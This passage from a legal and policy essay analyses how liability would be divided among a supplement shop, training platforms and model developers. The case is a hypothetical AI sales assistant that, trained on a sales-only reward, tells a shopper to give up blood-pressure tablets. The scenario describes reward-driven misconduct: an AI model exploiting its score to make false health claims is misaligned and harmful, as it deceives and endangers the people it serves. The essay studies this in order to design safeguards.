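An automated check of the shop's training answers on Tinker would cost less than a dollar. Suppose that dealing with false alarms brings the average to $10 a run. If one run in 10,000 led to a $600,000 injury that the check would have prevented, the expected loss would be $60 a run, and a platform without the check would look careless. At one run in 100,000, the expected loss would be only $6, and the platform could defend leaving the check out. Juries seldom do this arithmetic, but they weigh similar factors. Nobody knows which injury rate is more accurate, because the experiments on bad rewards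 counted harmful answers, not injuries.

The shopper must also prove that the platform's carelessness caused the harm, which means showing that a reasonable check would have caught the false claim and that somebody would then have fixed or blocked the assistant. This will be hard if the platform has already deleted the training answers.

A voluntary safeguard can create a legal duty. In many states, a company that takes on a service needed to protect other people must perform it with reasonable care, at least if someone relies on the service or poor performance increases the danger. Suppose the shop skipped its own medical test because OpenAI's test had a category for advice, and OpenAI ran that test carelessly. An injured shopper might have a claim against OpenAI, which would reply that it had told customers to run their own evaluations. The rule is sensible, but it gives platforms that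 are wary of liability a reason to promise fewer safeguards.

### Product liability and the maker of a component

Strict product liability does not require proof of carelessness. The claimant must show that the defendant supplied a product in the course of business, that the product was defective when it left the defendant's hands, and that the defect caused the injury. The defect can lie in how one item was made, in the design or in a missing warning.

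To decide whether a design is defective, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The shop had such an alternative because it could have given accuracy half the weight in its reward. Florida also lets foreseeable bystanders sue, so the shopper's father could have a claim there if the shopper had passed the assistant's advice on to him and he had stopped taking his own tablets.

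The shop would argue that words are not a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who became gravely ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. But it distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might also be one. A sales assistant resembles both the encyclopedia and the software in some respects.

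If the assistant is a product, the base model is a component of it. Under the rule that the Florida court applied, a component's maker is liable if the component was itself defective and caused the harm. The maker is also liable if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the finished product, and the integration made the product defective and so caused the harm.

The first situation hardly applies to Qwen's developer if Qwen answered medical questions carefully when released. The shopper could again argue that the model lost its caution too easily, but would probably need to identify an affordable method that would have made it last. The second situation doesn't apply to the developer at all, because the developer took no part in the shop's training.

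### Does running the training count as integration?

Suppose the shop trained Nova on Bedrock. The shopper could argue that Amazon did most of the integrating, because the training changed Nova itself and ran on Amazon's machines. A carmaker, by contrast, can install a car seat without changing the seat. If Nova's answers about medicines were cautious before the training, Amazon performed the step that removed that caution.

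Amazon would argue that it built what the customer ordered. Under the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, a supplier does not substantially participate in integrating a component into a product merely by making it to the buyer's specifications or giving technical help. The Florida court cited a case in which a company's work designing car seats with the carmaker Saturn did not count as substantial participation. A reward looks like a specification, and nobody at Amazon decided anything about supplements.

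The comparison with a manufacturer that follows a customer's specifications helps Amazon, but it is imperfect because the shop asked for sales and the training produced a false medical claim that the shop never specified. Amazon also understands better than the shop how a model can exploit a score. Courts often refuse to protect a manufacturer that follows an obviously dangerous specification, so Amazon's position would be weaker if it had seen the reward and trained the model anyway. But a court could easily side with Amazon if the case involved a standard service that handles every job automatically.

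Tinker is less involved in integration because the shop's own program controls each step, which also gives Tinker a stronger defence in Europe. The shopper could still argue that the adapter is itself a component and was defective when it left Tinker. No court seems to have ruled on an argument like this.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

In the closest American case, users could customise a chatbot's characters with written descriptions, though not with rewards. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in February 2024. He had become deeply attached to characters on the company's app, Character.AI, and had exchanged messages with one of them moments before his death. The defendants asked the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case. At that stage, a court assumes the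 claimant's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim.

In May 2025 the court let most of the case continue. It treated the app as a product where the claims arose from its design, such as its failure to check users' ages and its characters' human mannerisms, but not where they arose from the ideas or expressions in the conversations. The court reasoned that the harmful conversations had been possible only because of the alleged design defects. The defendants also argued that the First Amendment barred the claims, but the court was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

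The supplement shop's case would test this line between design and content. The injured shopper relied on one false sentence, which looks like content, but the sales-only reward was a design choice that made such sentences more likely. Evidence about the reward would therefore help the shopper considerably, because the shopper could then base the complaint on how the shop had the assistant built rather than on what it wrote.

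The part of the ruling about Google matters most to platforms. Google had not released Character.AI, but Garcia alleged that Google had invented and first built the underlying model, that it had contributed intellectual property, and that the app could not have existed without its cloud processors. The court held that these allegations, if true, could make Google liable as the maker of a component. Google would not have been liable on that basis merely because Character Technologies had used technology similar to what Google had published.

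The ruling treated the processors as part of a longer relationship that included the model's origins, so it doesn't establish that renting out processors alone makes a cloud company responsible for its customers' models. Bedrock with Nova has a similar combination, since Amazon made the base model and also supplies the computing, but Tinker with Qwen does not, because another company made Qwen.

Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reported that the court dismissed only one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Google said that it and Character.AI were entirely separate and that it had not designed or managed any part of the app. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial, so no court found that Google had supplied a component, that the app was defective or that anybody was liable for the death. The decision came from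 a trial court applying Florida law, so other courts may consider it but don't have to follow it.

### Knowingly helping with somebody else's wrong

A platform can also be liable for helping its customer commit a wrong. The claimant must show that the customer acted unlawfully and that the platform actually knew about it and gave substantial assistance. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack sued Twitter, Google and Facebook because the group had used their services. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because this kind of liability requires conscious and culpable participation, and the companies had treated the group's posts like everybody else's.

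An automated training service that accepts any lawful business looks much like Twitter in that case. Amazon would not know that the shop's assistant was making false claims, and carelessness does not count as knowledge. The Florida court noted that even ignoring warning signs generally falls short of actual knowledge. It still let the claim against Google continue, because Garcia alleged that Google's own researchers had reported the dangers of its models and that Google had adapted its services to Character Technologies' needs. A platform whose engineers help a customer design a reward would be closer to Google's alleged position.

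If Amazon learned from a complaint that the assistant was telling shoppers to give up their tablets and kept hosting it, a shopper could then plausibly claim that Amazon knew. The risk of such a claim could discourage a platform from reading its customers' training answers, since what it reads may later be used to prove what it knew. Negligence law creates the opposite incentive, because a court can ask what a reasonable platform would have found out.

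The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, briefly tried a broader approach with Rytr, a company whose AI writing assistant had a feature for customer reviews. According to the FTC's 2024 complaint, the feature could turn a few words into a review full of invented details, and some subscribers had produced thousands of reviews. The FTC accused Rytr of supplying the means of deception and obtained an order that barred it from selling any service dedicated to writing reviews.

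Two of the five commissioners dissented, objecting mainly to punishing the maker of a tool for what customers might do with it. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC set the order aside, concluding that the complaint had not met the legal requirements and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. A training platform is further from its customers' deception than Rytr was, because it sells a general method, not a feature for writing reviews. The FTC is therefore unlikely to use this theory against platforms for now. It could still act against the shop for false health claims, or against a platform that misdescribed its own safety tests.

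### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from claims that treat them as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If a customer posts a false review on a shop's website, the shop is generally not liable for it. Congress wrote the law in 1996 with people's posts in mind, and courts have not settled whether a language model's answers count as somebody else's information.

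The statute withholds protection from anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. The shop would have difficulty claiming protection, because it commissioned the assistant and rewarded the kind of answer that caused the harm. The platform could argue that the answer came from the shop, and AWS's contract classes a model's answers as the customer's content. But a contract between two companies can't determine what a federal statute means, and the platform trained and ran the model that produced the answer.

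In Section 230 cases, courts often ask whether a service contributed materially to what made the content unlawful. A platform that applied the shop's score without looking at it might argue that its contribution was neutral. The shopper would reply that the platform did more than pass on a message, because the training made the false claim more likely. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content might not be protected, but remarks at a hearing are not binding. *Garcia* also left the question open. Some courts decline to apply Section 230 to claims about a product's design, which gives the shopper another reason to focus on the reward.

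### The laws on frontier models

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on "frontier" models, which are those trained using more than 10^26 operations. California's law took effect in January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. All three count later training towards the threshold, so they might seem to cover customers who train models with custom rewards.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model by the total computing power used to train it, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies. A frontier developer is a person who has trained such a model, or started to, and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power on it to meet that definition. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the state's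 RAISE Act this year, uses the same definitions.

Suppose the shop further trains a base model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to make, and its own run adds about 9 × 10^17. The resulting assistant is still a frontier model, because its total exceeds 10^26 operations, but the shop is probably not a frontier developer, because it did not use that many itself. Doing so would cost it about $3 billion at the same price per operation.

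This reading leaves a gap. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company adds 2 × 10^25, the total crosses the threshold, but neither company has used enough computing power to be a frontier developer. A regulator might argue that the first company's operations count toward the second's total, since the laws count the original training run. But then the shop would become a frontier developer by spending $27 on a model that was already above the threshold, which the legislatures can hardly have intended.

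A Senate amendment proposed in the Illinois General Assembly would have released the original developer from responsibility for a version modified by an unrelated person, and would have covered the modifier only if they met the definition for that version. The definition in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, as the Senate passed it, omits this clause but counts fine-tuning the same way the other two states do.

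These laws have no separate category for training platforms. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies are not frontier developers if they only host, license, use or build on other developers' models. That list does not include running a customer's training, but a platform would still have to use more than 10^26 operations on one model to qualify as a frontier developer. The laws could cover a company such as Amazon or OpenAI for its own large models, whether or not customers train them.

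For those models, the laws do apply to the training business in one respect. "Deploying" a model includes making it available to others for modification, so a frontier developer must publish a report on the model's intended uses and any general restrictions before offering it for customer training. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and publish a safety framework that explains their own test for when a model has changed substantially enough to need a new report.

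None of this would help the shopper much. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving weapons of mass destruction, autonomous crime or a model escaping control. Developers must also report some smaller incidents, including an unauthorised modification that leads to an injury, but the shop's training would not count as one because the platform authorised it.

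The laws also do not address compensation. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, SB 53 does not impose downstream liability on developers. New York's law gives injured people no new right to sue and leaves existing remedies unchanged. It also preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible, and that could well be the customer that chose the reward.

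Illinois is the strictest of the three because it requires outside audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that large developers in Illinois must have an independent company check their compliance every year from 2028. The audits would cover the developer's obligations on catastrophic risk, not the safety of a supplement shop's reward. California's legislators dropped a similar requirement from their bill, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

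### California's ban on blaming the AI

Another California law, AB 316, applies to far more companies. Since January 2026, it has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law has no threshold for computing power, so even the shop's $27 training run could count as a modification.

The shop therefore could not argue in a California court that it was not responsible because the assistant had invented the claim about tablets on its own. The law probably bars the platform from making this argument too, at least if running the training counts as developing or modifying the model.

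AB 316 doesn't make anyone liable by itself. The shopper still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other wrong, and defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame each other. The platform can argue that the shop's reward caused the harm, and the shop can argue that it couldn't have foreseen what the training would do. In practice, the shop's argument may be hard to distinguish from a claim that the AI acted on its own. The law makes it harder for every company to blame the model, but it doesn't set rules for dividing responsibility among them.

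### Colorado's new test for modification

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI systems in 2024 but never put it fully into effect. xAI challenged the law in court, and the state's attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement, according to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026). In May 2026 the state replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gives the new law's effective date as 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it.

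Colorado's 2024 law treated a deliberate change as a substantial modification if it created a new foreseeable risk of discrimination. Under the new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the test is whether the change materially alters the system's purpose, judged by its intended, documented, advertised, configured or contracted use. A reward that makes a system more dangerous without changing its purpose would therefore not meet this test.

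The law does not cover the sales assistant in any case. It applies to decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, credit and health care, and expressly excludes marketing and product recommendations.

The shop's second model, which ranks job applicants, would be covered if it influenced hiring. The shop would be a deployer but not a developer, because the law exempts companies that build a system for internal use only. It would have to tell applicants that it uses the system and explain within 30 days how the system contributed to a rejection. Rejected applicants could have their data corrected and, where commercially reasonable, ask a person to reconsider. The shop would also have to keep compliance records for three years, but the law does not specifically require it to keep the reward or the training answers.

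The platform might be a developer if it configured or sold its model as part of such a hiring tool. It would then have to tell the shop about the model's limitations and training data. But the law exempts the maker of a component that ends up in a covered system without the maker's actual knowledge. A platform that vets its customers might therefore lose an exemption that it could have used if it had never asked why they wanted a model.

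Colorado also limits the indemnity clauses that platforms rely on. In discrimination cases, courts must divide fault between developer and deployer according to how much each contributed, and neither can use an indemnity to pass on liability for its own wrongdoing. Suppose a rejected applicant wins $100,000, and the court puts 80 per cent of the fault on the shop and 20 per cent on Amazon as the developer. Amazon could not use its standard contract to recover its $20,000 from the shop. The law would not block the indemnity, however, if Amazon had supplied the required information and had not intended, advertised or agreed to the shop's use of the model.

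Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. Applicants keep their existing rights to sue for discrimination. Colorado has no similar ban on indemnity clauses that cover a shopper's stroke, so the platform could still try to make the shop pay for that harm.

### The federal position in late 2026

The Trump administration has resisted new AI rules, particularly from the states. In December 2025 the president ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and the order named Colorado's old law. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the New York and California laws on frontier models could also be prime targets.

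Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reported in October that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former head of AI policy, wanted to hold developers financially responsible under existing law and argued that this would work better than new rules. However, the existing law on injuries is mostly state law, so the administration would be relying on 50 sets of rules about negligence and defective products, even though it objects to each state having its own AI rules.

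The president's new AI task force also warned companies on 9 October that they must immediately disclose incidents "involving their models" and remedy any harm. It did not specify the consequences of failing to comply. For a Qwen model the shop had trained on Bedrock, it is not obvious whether "their" would mean Qwen's developer, Amazon or the shop.

Legal experts told Eastland that existing product liability and cybersecurity laws may be too weak for what the administration wants, and that few precedents show who pays for damage caused by AI agents. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, said it was unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for the instructions they give. A custom reward makes these questions harder to settle, because the shop's only instruction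 was to sell, and the false claim emerged while another company's machines were carrying out that instruction.

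## Proposals for dividing duties and liability

Under existing law, usually only a lawsuit after an injury would settle whether the platform or the supplement shop should have caught the false claim about tablets. Researchers and legislators have proposed rules that would settle more of this beforehand. The fullest treatment is a March 2025 paper by Williams and colleagues on modified models in general. They write mainly about the EU and Britain, assume that governments will regulate the makers of powerful models, and ask what to do about everyone who changes those models afterwards.

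### Three routes for governments

A government could regulate the businesses that modify models, make the original developers control modification, or rely on injury law and voluntary guidance.

Regulating modifiers would let a regulator act against them directly, and honest modifiers would know what the law expected of them. The duties could be light, such as registering and updating the model's documentation, or heavy, such as writing a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its use. Williams and colleagues worry about the number of modifiers, since there are thousands, many of them small. Some would leave the market, and others would ignore the rules and bet on not being inspected. If all of them had to write safety cases, there might not be enough qualified people to write or check them. A modifier may also be unable to see the damage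 it has done.

One proposal is to regulate only businesses whose changes to a model could raise risk to an unacceptable level, and only where a duty on the business would reduce that risk. It is hard to write a test that identifies these businesses. The number of employees is easy to count but is a poor indicator of risk. The modified model's capabilities are a better indicator, but nobody can measure them until the modification is finished.

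The second route puts the duties on the original developer. The developer could be required to monitor customers' training and cut off anyone who trains on weapons data or damages the model's safeguards. It could also be required to block training above a certain size, such as 10 per cent of the computing power used to train the original model, or to check such jobs more closely. A duty to vet customers and turn away those who had broken the rules with an earlier model would require a central register of offenders. Other measures include testing in advance how modification might make the model dangerous, and leaving a safety margin for changes customers are likely to make.

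These duties would fall on fewer and richer companies, and several developers already carry out some of them. But the regulator would have no direct power over a customer who made a dangerous change. A developer might also avoid a limit on its own training by having a subsidiary do the training. Anxious developers could forbid modification or keep customers' conversations for long periods to prove that they had monitored them. Most of the measures are impractical once a model's weights are public, and even on a hosted service a customer can disguise harmful training data.

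Injury law can deal with harms that nobody predicted, and it costs careful businesses little until something goes wrong. But the injured person knows far less about the model than the companies do and may be unable to prove that they were careless. A legislature could help by requiring courts to presume that a company was responsible unless it proved otherwise. Guidance is quicker to produce but easy to ignore, although a court might use it to decide what a reasonable company would have done.

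Williams and colleagues recommend that governments issue guidance now, and that any law on original developers make them account for foreseeable modifications. Officials should then watch for harm from modified models and regulate modifiers only if it persists. The law that Williams and colleagues sketch for modifiers would apply only if the original model was already regulated and the modifier either significantly altered its safeguards on purpose or knowingly, or had some other reason to think the risk had become unacceptable. The modifier would then have to register, explain its changes and plans, and show that the risk was acceptable.

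The supplement shop would almost certainly escape responsibility, because its small Qwen model would probably not be regulated and the shop did not know it was weakening the model's caution about medicines. Heavy use of computing power could count as a warning sign, but Williams and colleagues suggest starting at about a tenth of the threshold for regulated models. With the EU's threshold for systemic risk, that would be 10^24 operations, roughly a million times the shop's run. The proposal suits deliberate removal of a model's safeguards against helping with weapons much better than it suits carelessness like the shop's. If the model were regulated, a warning from its original developer could change this, because a shop that had read that sales rewards can erode medical caution could no longer claim ignorance.

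### Measures a platform could carry out

Williams and colleagues do not treat the training platform as a separate party with its own duties, and they leave the question of whether hosting companies need regulating to later research. But a platform could carry out many of the measures they assign to the original developer, even for a model it did not make.

| Measure | What a platform that did not make the model could do |
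|---|---|
| Monitoring | Check the training answers as the run proceeds |
| Limits on modification | Refuse or pause certain jobs on its own service |
| Customer vetting | Ask about the business and its plans when it opens an account |
| Testing | Question the finished model before release |
| Sharing information | Pass on the developer's warnings and add lessons from other customers' runs |
| A safety margin in the base model | Nothing, because only the developer can build it in |

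This partly answers the objection about open weights, because Thinking Machines can watch the shop's training on Tinker even though Qwen's developer cannot. Williams and colleagues describe an EU law under which sellers of chemicals that could be used in bombs must check that a buyer has a legitimate purpose and report suspicious orders, whether or not they made the chemicals. By analogy, a platform could have its own duties because it handles the transaction, whoever made the model. Williams and colleagues do not propose this extension, which is an inference from their example.

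### SB 1047: a line at $10 million

California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that gave some duties to the owners of large computers. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an unofficial copy of the text, shows that the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. A company that fine-tuned one of these models counted as its developer under the bill if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

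Below that line, the original developer had to take reasonable care over both its model and any "derivatives", and its safety plan had to explain how it had tested for the risks of later modification. This seems to have been intended to avoid a gap like the one in the European guidelines, where possibly nobody has a provider's duties for a lightly modified model. But the definition counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, so a $27 run would, read literally, have produced neither a new covered model nor a derivative. A separate clause on copies combined with other software might still have covered the shop's assistant. In any case, the bill would not have applied to one shopper's stroke, because it dealt with mass casualties, damage of $500 million or more and comparable disasters.

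The owner of a computing cluster that could perform 10^20 operations per second had to record a customer's identity and business purpose whenever the customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. The owner also had to keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's models. Such a cluster could complete the shop's whole training run in less than a hundredth of a second, so its owner would not have had to ask the shop for this information.

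Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, and California's later law on frontier models has no such duty to check customers. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones, and that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He had greater dangers in mind, but his objection also applies to a cheap assistant that sells food supplements and answers questions about blood pressure.

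### The AI LEAD Act: a line at what the developer authorised

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill by the Democrat Richard Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley, would create a federal right to sue the developer of a defective AI system. It has no threshold for cost or computing power. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it intentionally misused the system or made a "substantial modification" to it. A substantial modification is a deliberate change that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated, and that alters, among other things, the system's purpose, function or design.

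The bill's definition of design includes fine-tuning, so almost any training would satisfy the second half of the test. The outcome would then depend almost entirely on what the developer authorised. If the shop trained Nova on Bedrock, Amazon authorised the training by selling it. On that reading, the shop made no substantial modification, and a court would have to dismiss the case against it if Amazon was a defendant and could pay. AWS's standard contract allocates liability in nearly the opposite way.

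Amazon could reply, as it could under the European directive, that it had never agreed to this reward. It could also argue that the shop was itself a developer, since the bill's definition includes anyone who designs or produces a system for their own commercial use. If courts accepted the first argument, platforms could easily avoid liability. They could forbid rewards that ignore accuracy in their terms, never check whether customers complied, and treat every bad reward as unauthorised.

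If the developer of an open-weight model is insolvent, or is abroad and beyond the court's reach, the deployer can be liable in its place and must then try to recover the money. For example, a shop using Qwen, which is made in China, could have to pay for a defect in the model. The bill would reduce this risk by requiring foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States. It has no separate role for a platform that trains another company's model, so a court would have to decide whether Thinking Machines had "produced" part of the assistant.

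The bill would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability, but it is unclear whether that includes the indemnities in platforms' contracts. SB 1047 was clearer because it would have voided terms that shifted liability for violating the act to customers in return for access.

The AI LEAD Act has made little progress. PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, lists the bill as with the Senate Judiciary Committee, and in late August 2026 PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed it only as introduced. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

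### Checking who the customer is

The U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers who open or keep accounts. The companies would also have had to report transactions with foreign customers that could lead to the training of a large AI model for malicious purposes. The department's export-control bureau, BIS, pointed out that other industries already have similar rules against fraud and terrorist financing.

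The rule probably would not have covered a service like Bedrock's training. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* explains that the definition included services whose customers control the operating system, storage and applications but not the hardware. A customer who only uploads questions and a reward controls much less. But i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, complained that the definition was vague enough to include almost any online service that lets users enter information.

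Identity checks help against hostile customers, but they don't stop a respectable customer from training a model on a bad reward. Under the Commerce Department's proposal, a Canadian supplement shop would have had to prove its identity, but could then have trained its assistant on a reward for sales. An American shop could have done the same without identifying itself. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from a Washington think tank, objected that the government had published too little evidence that the checks would work and that they could damage foreign customers' trust in American cloud companies.

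FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a page on the proposal, lists no final rule. In January 2025 the president revoked the executive order behind the reports on AI training, though the older order behind the identity checks seems to survive. BIS issued a narrower rule in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026) says the rule aims to stop customers from getting around export restrictions by using the chips remotely. Data centre operators therefore have to know where a large customer has its headquarters, but not what the customer is training or why.

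No proposal published in 2026 appears to set duties specifically for services that train models on customers' rewards.

### Should the cheapest preventer pay?

In a 1970 book, the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed a well-known theory of accident law that would place liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. This gives that party a reason to act and minimizes the combined cost of accidents and prevention. Applying the theory to custom reward models takes some guesswork, and the figures below are invented.

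Suppose that 1,000 shops train sales assistants on one platform, and that the expected harm to shoppers is $2 million a year. For $20,000, the platform can build one test for all the assistants that would prevent 70 per cent of the harm. Each shop can also have its assistant's answers reviewed by someone who knows the products. These reviews would cost $150 a shop, or $150,000 in total, and would halve the remaining harm.

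| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Platform's test | $20,000 | $600,000 | $620,000 |
| Shops' reviews | $150,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,150,000 |
| Both | $170,000 | $300,000 | $470,000 |

The platform is the cheapest preventer. Each dollar spent on its test prevents $70 of harm, while each dollar spent on reviews after the test prevents $2. But if the platform alone is liable, the shops have no financial reason to review anything, and the total stays at $620,000 instead of falling to $470,000. If only the shops are liable, the platform has no reason to build the test, and the total is $1.15 million. The theory works best when one party's precaution makes the other's pointless, but here both precautions are worth taking.

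This result depends on the two precautions catching different faults. If the reviews mostly found what the test had already found, and removed only a fifth of the remaining $600,000, they would cost $150,000 and save only $120,000. In practice, the two will probably catch somewhat different faults, because a platform's test can cover common illnesses and medicines, while the shop knows which of its capsules interfere with which tablets.

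The theory might still hold if the platform and the shops can bargain. A platform that was liable for everything would gain $300,000 if the shops spent $150,000 on reviews, so it could offer a discount to any shop that did one. But it would have to check that 1,000 shops had read the answers and not just ticked a box. If the shops were liable, each would gain from paying $20 towards the platform's test, and the platform could add that to its price. This bargain is easier, but a shop will pay for a test only if it suspects that its reward is dangerous.

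It can also be hard to say in advance who could prevent a harm at the lowest cost. CERRE imagines a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. One rates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that rating to set how readily it raises an alarm afterwards. A routine, well-planned update to the first system could make the second less reliable, even though nobody had changed the second. Either vendor or the hospital could have noticed the problem, so a court that had to choose one of them might well choose wrongly.

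### Bankruptcy, blind eyes and other objections

Liability makes a business more careful only if the business expects to pay. After the platform's test, each shop in the example has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $600,000 injury, so its expected loss is $600, and a $150 review reduces that loss by $300. If a shop has only $60,000 to lose, however, its expected loss is $60 and the review reduces it by only $30, so a rational shop would skip the review. Making the platform cover what bankrupt shops cannot pay would protect the injured person, but it would give the platform a reason to turn poorer shops away and would not make the remaining ones more careful.

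If a new law made platforms liable only for dangers they knew about, and not for those they should have found, it would give them even more reason not to read training answers. The 2024 proposal on cloud customers would have partly closed this gap, because its definition of knowledge included deliberately avoiding the facts, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*. That definition would cover a platform that switched off its monitoring after a complaint, but probably not one that had never monitored at all.

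New duties would burden small firms most. One response is to exempt them, and an analysis for the California State Assembly describes adding a revenue threshold to a later AI bill to spare start-ups. An exemption makes sense in a law about the largest models but would work poorly for custom rewards, because the typical customer is small and a shopper's injury is just as severe when the shop has five employees. A shared test is a better way to limit the burden on small customers, since it costs each shop in the example $20. It would still burden small platforms, because the test prevents $1,400 of harm per shop, and a platform with fewer than 15 such customers would spend more on the test than the value of the harm prevented. A test that a public body or an industry group maintained for all platforms would solve most of this problem.

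Privacy limits what a platform can reasonably check. Reading live conversations about people's illnesses is intrusive, and storing them for years is worse. But a platform can test the finished assistant with its own questions without reading anything shoppers wrote. Checking the training answers is slightly more invasive, because the questions came from old chats. The shop could remove names first, and an automated scanner could discard everything it did not flag.

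The most serious objection may be that platforms would turn away too many customers. A platform that earns $27 from a training run and fears a $600,000 claim could refuse all sellers of health products, including a pharmacy that would have made its assistant safer by rewarding accuracy. Some customers would then train their models elsewhere with no checks. The platform needs to be able to accept customers in risky industries at a predictable cost, which is a reason to tell it in advance what would count as enough care.

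### Dividing the loss

Sharing liability can give both parties a reason to act, and the invented figures show how wide the range of workable shares is. If the shops do their reviews, the platform's test reduces the harm from $1 million to $300,000. If the platform runs its test, the reviews reduce it from $600,000 to $300,000. Both precautions pay for themselves when

platform's share × $700,000 > $20,000

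shops' share × $300,000 > $150,000

Any share for the platform between about 3 and 50 per cent meets both conditions. A court or legislature could not calculate the ideal split, but with a range this wide it would not need to. If the costs were different, the range could be much narrower or disappear.

The AI LEAD Act proposes a version of this for developers and deployers who both contributed to an injury. Its wording is confusing because it makes each of them "jointly and severally liable", which normally means liable for the whole loss, but only for the portion each one caused. Extending the idea to a platform that only ran the training is an inference. Such an extension would need a limit like Colorado's on indemnities, because a platform that could pass its share back to solvent shops would have no financial reason to test.

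### A defence for platforms that test properly

A legislature could instead exempt a platform from liability if it met a set testing standard. In the example, the platform would spend $20,000 on testing to avoid liability, and the shops would bear the remaining $600,000, which would give them good reason to review their assistants. Both sides would take precautions, and the platform could accept health sellers without risking ruin.

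Nobody appears to have proposed exactly this for training services, but there are partial precedents. The 2024 proposal would have let the Commerce Department exempt cloud companies from the identity checks if they had approved programmes for deterring abuse. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* reports that the institute was working with an industry alliance on options for such programmes. SB 1047 and the AI LEAD Act offer less protection. Under SB 1047, the quality of a developer's safety plan was relevant, but not conclusive, in deciding whether it had taken reasonable care. Under the AI LEAD Act, a court may consider a product's compliance with safety regulations and still find it defective.

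That caution is sensible, because a full defence protects the platform even if the standard is weak. If the approved test prevented 10 per cent of the harm instead of 70, the platform would still escape liability, and $900,000 of harm would remain even after the shops' reviews. A standard for health sellers would have to specify which questions to ask, how many to ask and how many failures to allow. It should also end the defence once a platform learns of a dangerous answer and does nothing.

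Williams and colleagues describe two approaches from other industries that could help with the details. The maker of a generic drug has to show that the drug is equivalent to the original. A platform could likewise compare the shop's assistant with the untouched base model on the same questions about medicines, and investigate if the assistant did worse. In aviation, regulators classify a change as minor or major according to its effect on factors such as weight, strength and reliability, not its cost. A platform could similarly run a brief automatic test on a model trained to sort invoices and the full test on one trained by a seller of health products.

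### Declarations and records

To choose the right test, the platform has to know what the assistant is for. Williams and colleagues' sketch would require modifiers to tell a regulator what they intend to do with the model, and SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to ask customers about their business purpose. A written declaration to the training platform would extend these ideas. It could be a single page stating what the reward measures, who will talk to the model, and whether they are likely to ask about health, money or the law. A fraudster would lie, but the supplement shop would have no reason to. If it answered that the reward measures sales and that some of its shoppers are ill, that would be enough to trigger the medical test. A false declaration would also help a court divide the blame.

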